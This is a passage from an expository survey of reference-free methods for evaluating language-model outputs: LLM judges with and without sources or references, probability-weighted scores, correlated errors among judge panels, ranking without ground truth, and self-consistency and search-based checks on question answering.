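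Support for the target language mattered more than support for the source language. Qwen3-4B gave an average score of 0.65 when its documentation listed only the target language as supported, compared with 0.41 when it listed only the source language. ReMedy gave the highest scores in 40% of translation directions, but MetricX had the highest overall average. The test contained no deliberately bad translations, so a program that gave every text a 1 would have ranked first, and these rankings should be read with caution. A low average is more informative, because using such an evaluator to filter training data would discard good translations.

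### What an LLM judge needs to receive

An LLM judge can compare an output with its source if it receives the source. In an October 2026 study of seven public datasets, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how much this matters by giving judges the same prompt with and without the source. They recorded 83 predictions with numerical pass marks before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their pass mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the records in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

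In one example from RAGTruth, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the retrieved passages didn't include this information. A judge that received only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The clearest results come from LLM-AggreFact, where three judges had to decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims that people had labelled. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Some gain was inevitable, because a judge without the document can only guess from how plausible the claim sounds. Without the document, a better judge made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only about one point higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it costs 10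 to 17 times as much.

On RAGTruth, the benefit of giving the judge the source depends on how its complaints are matched to the errors that people marked. When a small language model decided which complaints identified an error, having the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When any complaint that quoted the faulty words counted, the share fell from 95% to 92%, because the judge quoted so much of the text when it lacked the source. No person checked the matches, so LLM-AggreFact is stronger evidence.

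Giving the judge a reference instead of the source had opposite effects on accuracy for summaries and questions. Both columns show balanced accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Extra material for the judge | News summaries (FRANK) | Question answering (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source (the article, or a passage with the answer) | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
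| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On news summaries, the judge caught 93% of the false sentences without seeing the article, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the article reduced these false alarms to 31%, but adding a reference summary raised them to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and an article. A correct sentence would then look unsupported if the reference left out the fact it states. They repeated the reference experiments three times with nearly the same results, but only on one summary dataset and with one judge.

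A question with one correct answer doesn't have this problem. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. A fairer comparison is the share of hallucinated answers caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage. This experiment was exploratory, with no recorded prediction.

The judge did worse when the prompt included the question. Its balanced accuracy was 0.790 with only the answer and 0.645, the figure in the table, with both the question and the answer. It flagged 54% of correct answers when it had the question and 20% when it didn't. Perhaps the question led it to generate its own answer, which was often wrong. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

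A judge can work from a small part of the source. On RAGTruth answers, a judge shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and hardly changed the share of errors found. In a separate test, giving the judge a document from a different example raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9.

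Even the right source did not always help. On summaries of long documents in HaluEval, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For translations from English, it lowered the share of errors that the judge found by 7 points in German and 11 points in Russian. Kumar and colleagues think the source made the judge focus on whether the translation kept the meaning, in languages it handles less well than English. Many translation errors, such as bad grammar, are visible without the source, so a judge that focuses less on them may find fewer errors overall.

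### Revising an output in response to complaints

Some systems send a judge's criticisms back to the model so it can revise its output. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with checkable requirements (such as a maximum length), factual questions and school maths problems. Automatic checks, not a judge, scored the revisions. The table shows the share of requirements met or of answers that were correct.

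| Feedback to the model | Instructions (IFEval) | Questions (HaluEval) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A request to revise, with no complaints | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The automatic check's own findings | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The 14-point drop on instructions came from complaints about things that were fine, and from side effects of acting on those complaints. The model broke 331 requirements it had previously met and fixed 90. When asked only to revise, it broke 56 and fixed 98. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the judge's complaints lowered the result each time, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

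However, the "source" for the instruction and maths tasks was the task itself, so the judge without it had no description of what the model had to do. Few real systems would use a judge in this way. In a more realistic version, the judge received the user's request without its requirements on format, length and wording, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On the factual questions, the judge had the question but not the passage, and its criticism made the answers worse by about as much as a bare request to revise did. The evidence that poor feedback is worse than none therefore comes mainly from the instruction tasks.

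With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, complaints made without the source again lowered all three results. When the judge had the source, its complaints raised them by 6 to 16 points, much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. Access to the source is therefore not enough if the judge still raises too many false complaints.

### What source checks miss

"Residents complained about parking" is faithful to the article about the bridge, but it is a bad summary because it leaves out the council's decision. Researchers call support from the source *faithfulness* and coverage of the main points *relevance*. Checking entailment tests only faithfulness. QuestEval also tests relevance, using questions generated from the article, but it has to identify which questions matter.

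Gigant and colleagues propose a simple reference-free score for relevance. It gives more weight to phrases that are frequent in the document but rare in other documents, then adds up the weights of the phrases that appear in the summary. A length penalty stops the full document from scoring highest. The table shows system-level correlations with human ratings of relevance.

| Score | News articles | Scientific papers | Government reports |
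|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted phrases from the source | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1, which needs a reference | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On the two kinds of long document, counting words shared with a reference worked best, possibly because a reference summary records a person's decision about what matters, which the source alone does not contain. The long-document results cover only 12 systems and 18 documents of each kind, so they are imprecise. The phrase score is also easy to exploit, since a program could copy the phrases with the highest weights.

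A source check also cannot catch errors copied from the source. If the article gives the wrong cost for the bridge, a summary that repeats the figure will pass, and one that corrects it will fail.

Translation scores can miss errors even when the source is enough to identify them. Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic scores were too lenient when a Swedish sentence meaning "One of the cucumbers grew bigger" was translated as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger", because most of the sentence was right. In another of their examples, the last line of a Swedish dialogue about a forgotten purse means "Oh! Sorry, but please take it with you", but a system translated it as "Oh! Excuse me, but take it kindly." Even a person could misread the Swedish that way without the rest of the dialogue, so a program that scores one sentence at a time may lack the context to catch the error.

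## Language models as judges of open-ended writing

A wedding speech or a short story usually has no source to check it against, and many different versions would be good. The most common way to score such writing without a reference is to give an LLM judge the request, the output and some criteria, and ask it for a verdict.

### Setting up a judge

A *pairwise* prompt shows the judge two outputs and asks which is better. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that tells the judge to check whether each output follows the instruction precisely, is factually correct and avoids needless explanation. The judge may answer only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". Judges tend to favour one position, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

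A *single-score* prompt gives the judge one output to rate, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. If there are several criteria, the judge can rate them all in one request or each in a separate request. Separate requests cost more, but they keep a high rating on one criterion from raising the ratings on the others.

Pairwise judging is usually more accurate than rating each output separately. In tests by Shi and colleagues, 11 open-weight judges agreed with people's preferences on 72.3% of pairs when they saw both outputs, and on 67.8% when they rated each one separately. But comparing every pair among n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, so five outputs for each of 60,000 instructions require 600,000 comparisons, compared with 300,000 separate ratings. A pairwise choice also doesn't show whether either output is good.

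### Why ratings bunch together

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate two responses to each of 5,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 had already picked the better response in each pair. The preferred responses often averaged above 8, but several judges gave the rejected ones between 7 and 8.

Such a narrow range produces many ties. On the scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, the same rating in 42.5% and a lower rating in 7.4%. The wider scale reduced ties to 27.1%. The ratings also changed from run to run. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

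Girrbach and colleagues think judges give high scores because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. If nearly every text gets a 7, 8 or 9, only three points on a ten-point scale are useful for telling texts apart.

LLM judges' ratings don't always cluster at the top of the scale, though. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that LLM judges mostly rated below people. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of human ratings were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any LLM judge's ratings. The human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions. An LLM judge's average rating is therefore hard to interpret without some human ratings to correct it.

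### Reading the score from probabilities

A *probability-weighted score* uses the judge's token probabilities for all the ratings on the scale, not just the rating it writes:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Suppose a judge reads two stories and gives these probabilities:

| | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Most likely rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.3 |
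| Second story | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.7 |

The most likely rating is 8 for both, so using it alone would discard the difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss as a main source of inconsistent scores. The weighted score also stays the same from run to run because it involves no random sampling.

Another method is to ask the judge model whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes, then divides by the combined probability of the yes and no tokens. If the yes tokens total 0.54 and the no tokens total 0.06, the score is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. Both methods need access to token probabilities, which commercial services may provide only for the most likely tokens.

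A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's activations (the numbers inside the network) at the point where the rating would appear, rather than from the judge's answer. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They also tried a version that needs no ratings, using strong models' responses as good examples and weak models' responses as bad ones.

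The table shows the percentage of cases in which each score picked the preferred response, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ties between written ratings were broken at random. The probes were trained on preference pairs.

| Judge | Written rating, 1 to 10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
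| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

Weighted scores helped three judges and hurt Qwen3. Prometheus, a model trained to judge, failed because it did not follow the new prompts. The gains also varied by benchmark. For Llama, weighting added 13 points on one benchmark but only 2 on responses from the dataset that had produced so many ties. The probabilities on that dataset apparently contained little information about which of two tied responses was better.

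Weighting also did little to bring scores closer to ratings by people or GPT-4. For Llama, the average correlation was 0.60 with weighting and 0.61 without. Its main benefit is therefore separating outputs that would otherwise tie. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that using the probabilities usually beats taking a single rating, but that the best rating scale depends on the judge and the dataset.

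Training on expert ratings teaches probes the experts' scale, which gives them an advantage over the judge's own score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) therefore fitted a simple model to the judge's five rating probabilities, using the same 1,280 expert-rated summaries that the probes were trained on. For fluency, this closed most of the gap between the judge's score and the probe, so much of the knowledge that seemed hidden was available in the output probabilities.

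### Judging Chinese writing with and without references

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,302 Chinese writing tasks in 12 genres, from fiction to contracts. In some tasks, a model fills in missing paragraphs. In others, it writes from an outline or from little more than a topic. For 221 of the tasks, people with a background in writing rated texts by nine models on a scale from 1 to 5.

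Tree-of-Writing, the paper's own judging method, scores aspects such as logic, language and paragraphing separately. For each task, a language model sets the weight of each aspect in advance, and the final score is the weighted sum. A judge that gives only an overall score can weigh the aspects differently from one text to the next without anyone noticing. In the main experiment, where the judges compared texts with human-written references, Tree-of-Writing had a system-level correlation of 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.89 for a detailed rubric and 0.75 for BLEU.

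An experiment on a subset of 300 repeated the judging without references. The table shows system-level Pearson correlations with human ratings.

| Judge and method | With a reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini, plain prompt | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.72 | 0.42 |
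| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that Tree-of-Writing does not need references, while the other methods get worse without them. But the plain Gemini judge improved greatly without a reference, and they do not explain why. Each correlation is based on only nine systems, so a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93, and even the large differences in the table may be due to chance.

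The effect of the reference's source was equally irregular. With DeepSeek as the judge, references written by OpenAI's o3-mini gave higher correlations than human-written ones for all three methods. With Gemini, human-written references gave higher correlations for the rubric and Tree-of-Writing, but much lower ones for the plain prompt.

Another test used 50 texts damaged by dropping or repeating passages or by converting them to the wrong genre. Tree-of-Writing gave lower scores in every case. A judge that chose its own criteria and weights lowered its average score by only 0.06 when passages were missing, and raised it by 0.82 when the texts were turned into poems.

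### References from a stronger model

The experiments by Shi and colleagues are larger and give a clearer result. They used five sets of output pairs in which people had marked the better output, covering general instructions, conversations and summaries. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and the 11 judges were smaller or weaker models. These are some of the judges' accuracies, in percent:

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
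|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 85.9 |

Shi and colleagues report that references raised the average accuracy of all 11 judges from 73.7% to 79.1%. Their figures for the individual judges average 75.8% without references and 80.0% with them, so the true gain may be closer to four points. The prompt has to explain how to use the reference. With two older prompts that gave less guidance, references raised accuracy by only about two points.

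Weak judges gained the most from references, which suggests that a reference passes on some of the stronger model's ability. GPT-4o gained less than one point from its own references, and without any reference it was 86.8% accurate, better than all 11 judges were with one. Someone who can afford GPT-4o may therefore get better results by using it as the judge, unless each request has many outputs, since one reference can serve for all of them.

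Better references can still help strong judges. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time without a reference, 86.8% with references it wrote itself, and 88.4% after people corrected those references.

The study also trained two small models using each model's own verdicts on its outputs. The models did better on both benchmarks when they judged their outputs with references, although another LLM judge scored the benchmarks. Both models improved substantially on coding and maths, where a reference often contains the right answer. One of them gained much less on creative tasks.

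### Why failing to reject parity does not show equality

*LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) evaluates systems that answer questions about data with a chart and an explanation. A request such as "show profit by state" has several good answers, so the paper's 13 scores use no reference chart, only the request, the data, the response and any earlier conversation. One score recomputes the chart's values from the data, and another uses an LLM judge to rate how insightful the explanation is.

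On 120 responses, the median correlation with expert ratings was 0.60. Correlations were 0.68 to 0.74 for scores that a program could largely check against the data, and 0.42 to 0.52 for the LLM judge's ratings of insight and coherence. For 11 of the 13 scores, Palani and Setlur found no significant difference between the score's correlation with the experts and that of an older, reference-based version.

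This doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. A significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. Small samples rarely provide such data. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time comes up heads six times in ten flips, the result is consistent with a fair coin, but it doesn't show that the coin is fair. Palani and Setlur estimate that they would need about 400 responses for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in correlation. They also corrected for making 13 comparisons, which makes each difference harder to detect. They therefore describe the two versions as indistinguishable at this sample size, not as equivalent.

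To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers have to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Rao and Callison-Burch do this with a margin of five percentage points in accuracy, although they chose it after seeing the data. Of their 27 comparisons between a cheap classifier and LLM judges, eight showed a significant difference, eight showed parity, and 11 were inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would have grouped the parity and inconclusive results together as 19 cases of "no significant difference".

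Some evidence suggests that the reference-free scores are sometimes better. Palani and Setlur examined 36 responses on which the two versions disagreed strongly. They attributed 24% of the disagreements to true errors, 44% to valid answers that differed from the reference, and the rest to differences in wording.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Combining several judges improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a classifier, Jev, with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 decisions about whether, or how well, an output met a criterion. Jev might be expected to make different mistakes from the LLM judges because it writes no text and returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

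The test used the 12 errors about which the classifier Jev was most confident in each of seven datasets with graded ratings. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

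Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. In the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. But the pattern also appeared on items where the raters were unanimous. The median verdict of a group of judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the best judge alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, then

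effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, use the same formula.

| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Effective votes |
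|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 model families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges based on 5 open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The strongest models had the most similar errors, even though they came from different companies. Mixing strong and weak models added independent evidence but didn't necessarily make the majority vote more accurate. On 400 pairs of responses, the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11 models.

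A panel is still a reasonable hedge when there are no human labels to show which judge is best. In Kohli's tests, which mainly covered whether one sentence implies another, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge.

The greater danger is reading too much into agreement among judges. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make one system appear significantly better than another when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues found that counting votes this way changed the conclusion in up to 28% of their comparisons.

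### Ranking models in groups of three

Shared errors also limit a method that ranks models without references or a trusted judge. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, reason that an expert and a knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. They take three models at a time and have each one judge the other two. If two models both rank the third lower, the method treats it as the worst of the three. The judging model doesn't have to state an opinion, because a program can measure which of the other two gives answers closer to the judging model's.

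The simpler of the two procedures removes the worst model from a group of three, brings in the next one and repeats this until only two are left. It then ranks the removed models in the same way. The fuller procedure runs every possible group of three and gives more weight to models that win often.

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a condition under which a group of three is certain to identify its worst model. Suppose the models are right on 90%, 80% and 60% of questions, and no two ever give the same wrong answer. The best model is wrong on 10% of questions, so the second-best must agree with it on at least 80% − 10% = 70%. The worst model is right on only 60%, so it can't agree with either of the others on more than that. Both therefore rank it last. In general, with accuracies a₁ > a₂ > a₃ and a share m of questions on which two models may give the same wrong answer, the condition is

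a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m

If m is 15% in this example, the right-hand side falls to 55% and the guarantee no longer holds. The method can still work when the condition fails, but it needs a clear gap in quality and few shared errors. It did badly in simulated multiple-choice tests with very few options, because weak models often gave the same wrong answer and so voted for one another.

The method did better on news summaries, where there are many ways to be wrong. With 40 models and 3,000 articles, the fuller procedure's ranking had an overlap of 0.89 with the reference-based ranking, where 1 means identical. A ranking that used the most common phrases from all the summaries as a makeshift reference had an overlap of 0.81. But the method and the reference-based ranking both measured word overlap, so this doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way. In the only test against human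 preferences, the method correctly identified the best and worst of four chatbots but swapped the middle two.

Similarity to another model's answer is a poor measure of quality for stories and speeches, because two excellent stories on the same theme may have little in common. Scoring by similarity would probably favor the model with the most typical style.

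## Why question answering resists reference-free scoring

Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. If someone asks a language model when she won the chemistry prize, the wrong answer "1903" has the same form as the correct answer "1911", is equally fluent and is about as relevant to the question.

Most of the scores described so far respond to features that right and wrong answers to a question share. A rough measure of overall quality can still rank long essays sensibly, because one wrong date does little harm to an essay. But when a question asks only for a date, a wrong date makes the whole answer wrong.

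### What a judge can check an answer against

Other questions give a judge more to work with.

| Where the answer comes from | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" | A fact that is not in the input |
| A supplied passage | "According to this biography, when did she win it?" | The passage |
| A calculation, program or proof | "What are the prime factors of 391?" | A check that a computer can run |

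A supplied passage makes judging an answer similar to checking a summary against its article. It helps the answering model as well as the judge. Kumar and colleagues had two models answer questions from HaluEval, the dataset on which a passage also made their judge much more accurate. Without the passage, Llama 3.1 8B got 32% right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45%. With half the passage they got 78% and 81%, and with all of it 93% and 95%. An irrelevant passage lowered both to 20%.

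A program can check some answers even if nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If a model says that the prime factors of 391 are 17 and 23, a program can confirm that their product is 391 and that both are prime. If a model writes a function that sorts lists, a program can run it on thousands of random lists and confirm that each result is in order and contains the original items. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

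These checks cover only what someone has specified. A function that finds the median by taking the middle item of the sorted list passes a test on three numbers, but it fails on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original question, the proof is valid but answers a different question.

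For questions answered from memory, neither kind of check is available. The judge has to rely on its own memory, which may contain the same mistake as the answer.

### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLM judges grade answers to questions that the judges themselves get wrong. The figures below are from the paper's 2026 revision.

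Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The model has to work out the effect on her 2023 accounts. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months to December. A scorer could check this arithmetic with a calculator, but not whether the accounting standard allows this treatment for telephones.

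The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test set. Six language models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and three people graded each one. The graders failed any response with a wrong step. The main experiment used the 1,036 responses on which they reached a clear verdict.

Five of the six models then judged each response correct or incorrect with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with the human-written reference. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 with no reference, 0.52 with its own reference and 0.68 with the human-written one.

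The differences are much larger on the questions that a judge had answered wrongly. The table shows kappa, where 0 means chance agreement.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Same: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Same: own reference | Same: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
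| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was little better than chance at judging answers to questions it had answered incorrectly. A rephrased prompt gave a similar pattern, with kappa rising from 0.10 without the reference to 0.67 with it. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first did not help, because that reference was wrong on the same questions.

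Kappa depends on how common correct responses are, so it is safer to compare figures within one set of questions than across the two. With human references, for example, GPT-4o's kappa was higher on the questions it had missed (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59), although its F1 was almost the same on both. The experiment also somewhat favours judges given the human reference, because the human graders saw that reference too and were told to treat it as correct. This could explain some of the general gain, but not why the gain is so much larger on the questions the judges missed.

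The likely explanation is that a judge repeats its own mistakes when it grades. A model that wrongly dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1903 will accept that date from other models and reject the correct answer, 1911. Consistent with this, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses. The difference was particularly large when the judges had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves.

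A reference helps mainly by being correct, whoever wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared five kinds of reference across all the judges:

| Reference given to the judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by people to contain an error | 0.21 |

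A team can therefore get most of the benefit with less work by having people verify model-written answers instead of writing their own. References can also matter more than the choice of judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached 0.63 overall, well above GPT-4o without them.

These judges date from 2024, and newer models would answer more of the questions correctly. But developers also test newer models on harder questions. When they test the strongest model available, there may be no judge that can answer the questions it misses.

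Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found a similar problem in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller, and the changes were generally improvements when compared with human labels. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

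### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach is to ask the answering model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. The temperature has to be high enough for the answers to vary. Suppose that ten samples for the Curie question come out like this:

| Answer | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| "1911" | 3 |
| "In 1911" | 2 |
| "She won it in 1911" | 1 |
| "1903" | 2 |
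| "In 1903" | 1 |
| "1921" | 1 |

The simplest method is a *majority vote* that ignores differences in wording. 1911 gets six votes, 1903 gets three and 1921 gets one, so the program picks 1911 and reports 60% confidence.

*SelfCheckGPT*, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, scores each sentence of a longer answer. One version works as follows:

1. The model writes the answer that needs checking, then writes ten more answers to the same question.
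2. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the ten others and decides whether the other answer supports it.
3. The sentence's score is the share of the ten answers that do not support it.

Suppose the first answer is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the chemistry prize in 1903." If all ten other answers mention Warsaw but only three give 1903, the first sentence scores 0 and the second scores 0.7. The method therefore shows which part of the answer is doubtful.

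*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If the k groups contain shares p₁ to p_k of the samples, then

semantic entropy = −[p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k]

With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. Without grouping answers by meaning, the six different wordings in the table would have an entropy of 1.70, because "1911" and "In 1911" would count as different answers.

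All three methods can detect guessing, because a model that invents a biography for an obscure researcher will probably invent different details each time. But if the model has learned the wrong year, it may answer "1903" in all ten samples. The majority vote then gives a confidence of 100%, and SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both give 0, the same scores that ten correct answers would receive.

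Drawing more samples shows more precisely which answer the model gives most often, but not whether that answer is true. Suppose there are only two plausible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority of 11 samples is then right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples about 98% of the time. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. Some training methods nevertheless reward a model for giving its own majority answer.

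Judging has the same limitation. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) splits an LLM judge's error on an answer into its average over many runs and the variation around that average. Averaging more runs reduces only the variation, and the remaining error can be large. Krumdick and colleagues took majority votes over five runs, and GPT-4o's kappa was still only 0.16 on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

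Sampling several models instead of one may not help much either. Models trained on similar text could share factual errors, just as the judges tested by Rao and Callison-Burch shared grading errors.

Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. Ten different answers to "Name a winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" can all be right. Judges can also give inconsistent verdicts on correct answers. Feng and colleagues ran four LLM judges twice and found that "cannot judge" was among their least repeatable verdicts. Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received it were correct, so discarding them would mostly remove good answers.

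Agreement among a model's sampled answers is still useful when it tracks accuracy on the questions being asked. It did so for short answers from the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, but not for models instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning. A team therefore needs labelled questions to check whether 60% agreement means roughly 60% accuracy for its own model.

### Judges that look up the answer

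If the input does not contain the fact, a judge can search for it. TALE (Tool-Augmented LLM Evaluation), which Badshah, Emami and Sajjad proposed in 2025, gives an LLM judge access to web search. The judge writes a query, collects and summarises the results, and searches again if they don't settle the question. It then grades the answer against the evidence it found. This makes grading an answer given from memory similar to grading one based on a supplied passage, except that the judge has to find the passage itself.

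The judge's search query affects whether it catches a wrong answer. To check "1903" as the year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a judge might search for "Marie Curie Nobel Prize 1903" and find many reliable pages confirming that she won a Nobel Prize that year. A careless judge could accept the answer without noticing that those pages are about the physics prize. Searching for "year Marie Curie won Nobel Prize in Chemistry" avoids this problem.

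Feng and colleagues built this precaution into their grader, FactForm, which writes its search queries from the question alone. It works through several sources of evidence in a fixed order:

1. If the answer matches a listed reference, it gets 1.
2. If it does not match, a language model compares it with a short note based on Wikipedia. Support from the note gives 1 and contradiction gives 0.
3. If the answer differs from the references and the note does not settle the matter, the model uses its own knowledge, which gives 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".

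Partial and less specific answers get intermediate scores when the note doesn't address them, and a false statement about the main point cuts any score to a quarter of its value. The final score is 0.9 times this result plus 0.1 times the model's overall estimate that the answer is correct. An answer that the references omit but the note supports could therefore score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999.

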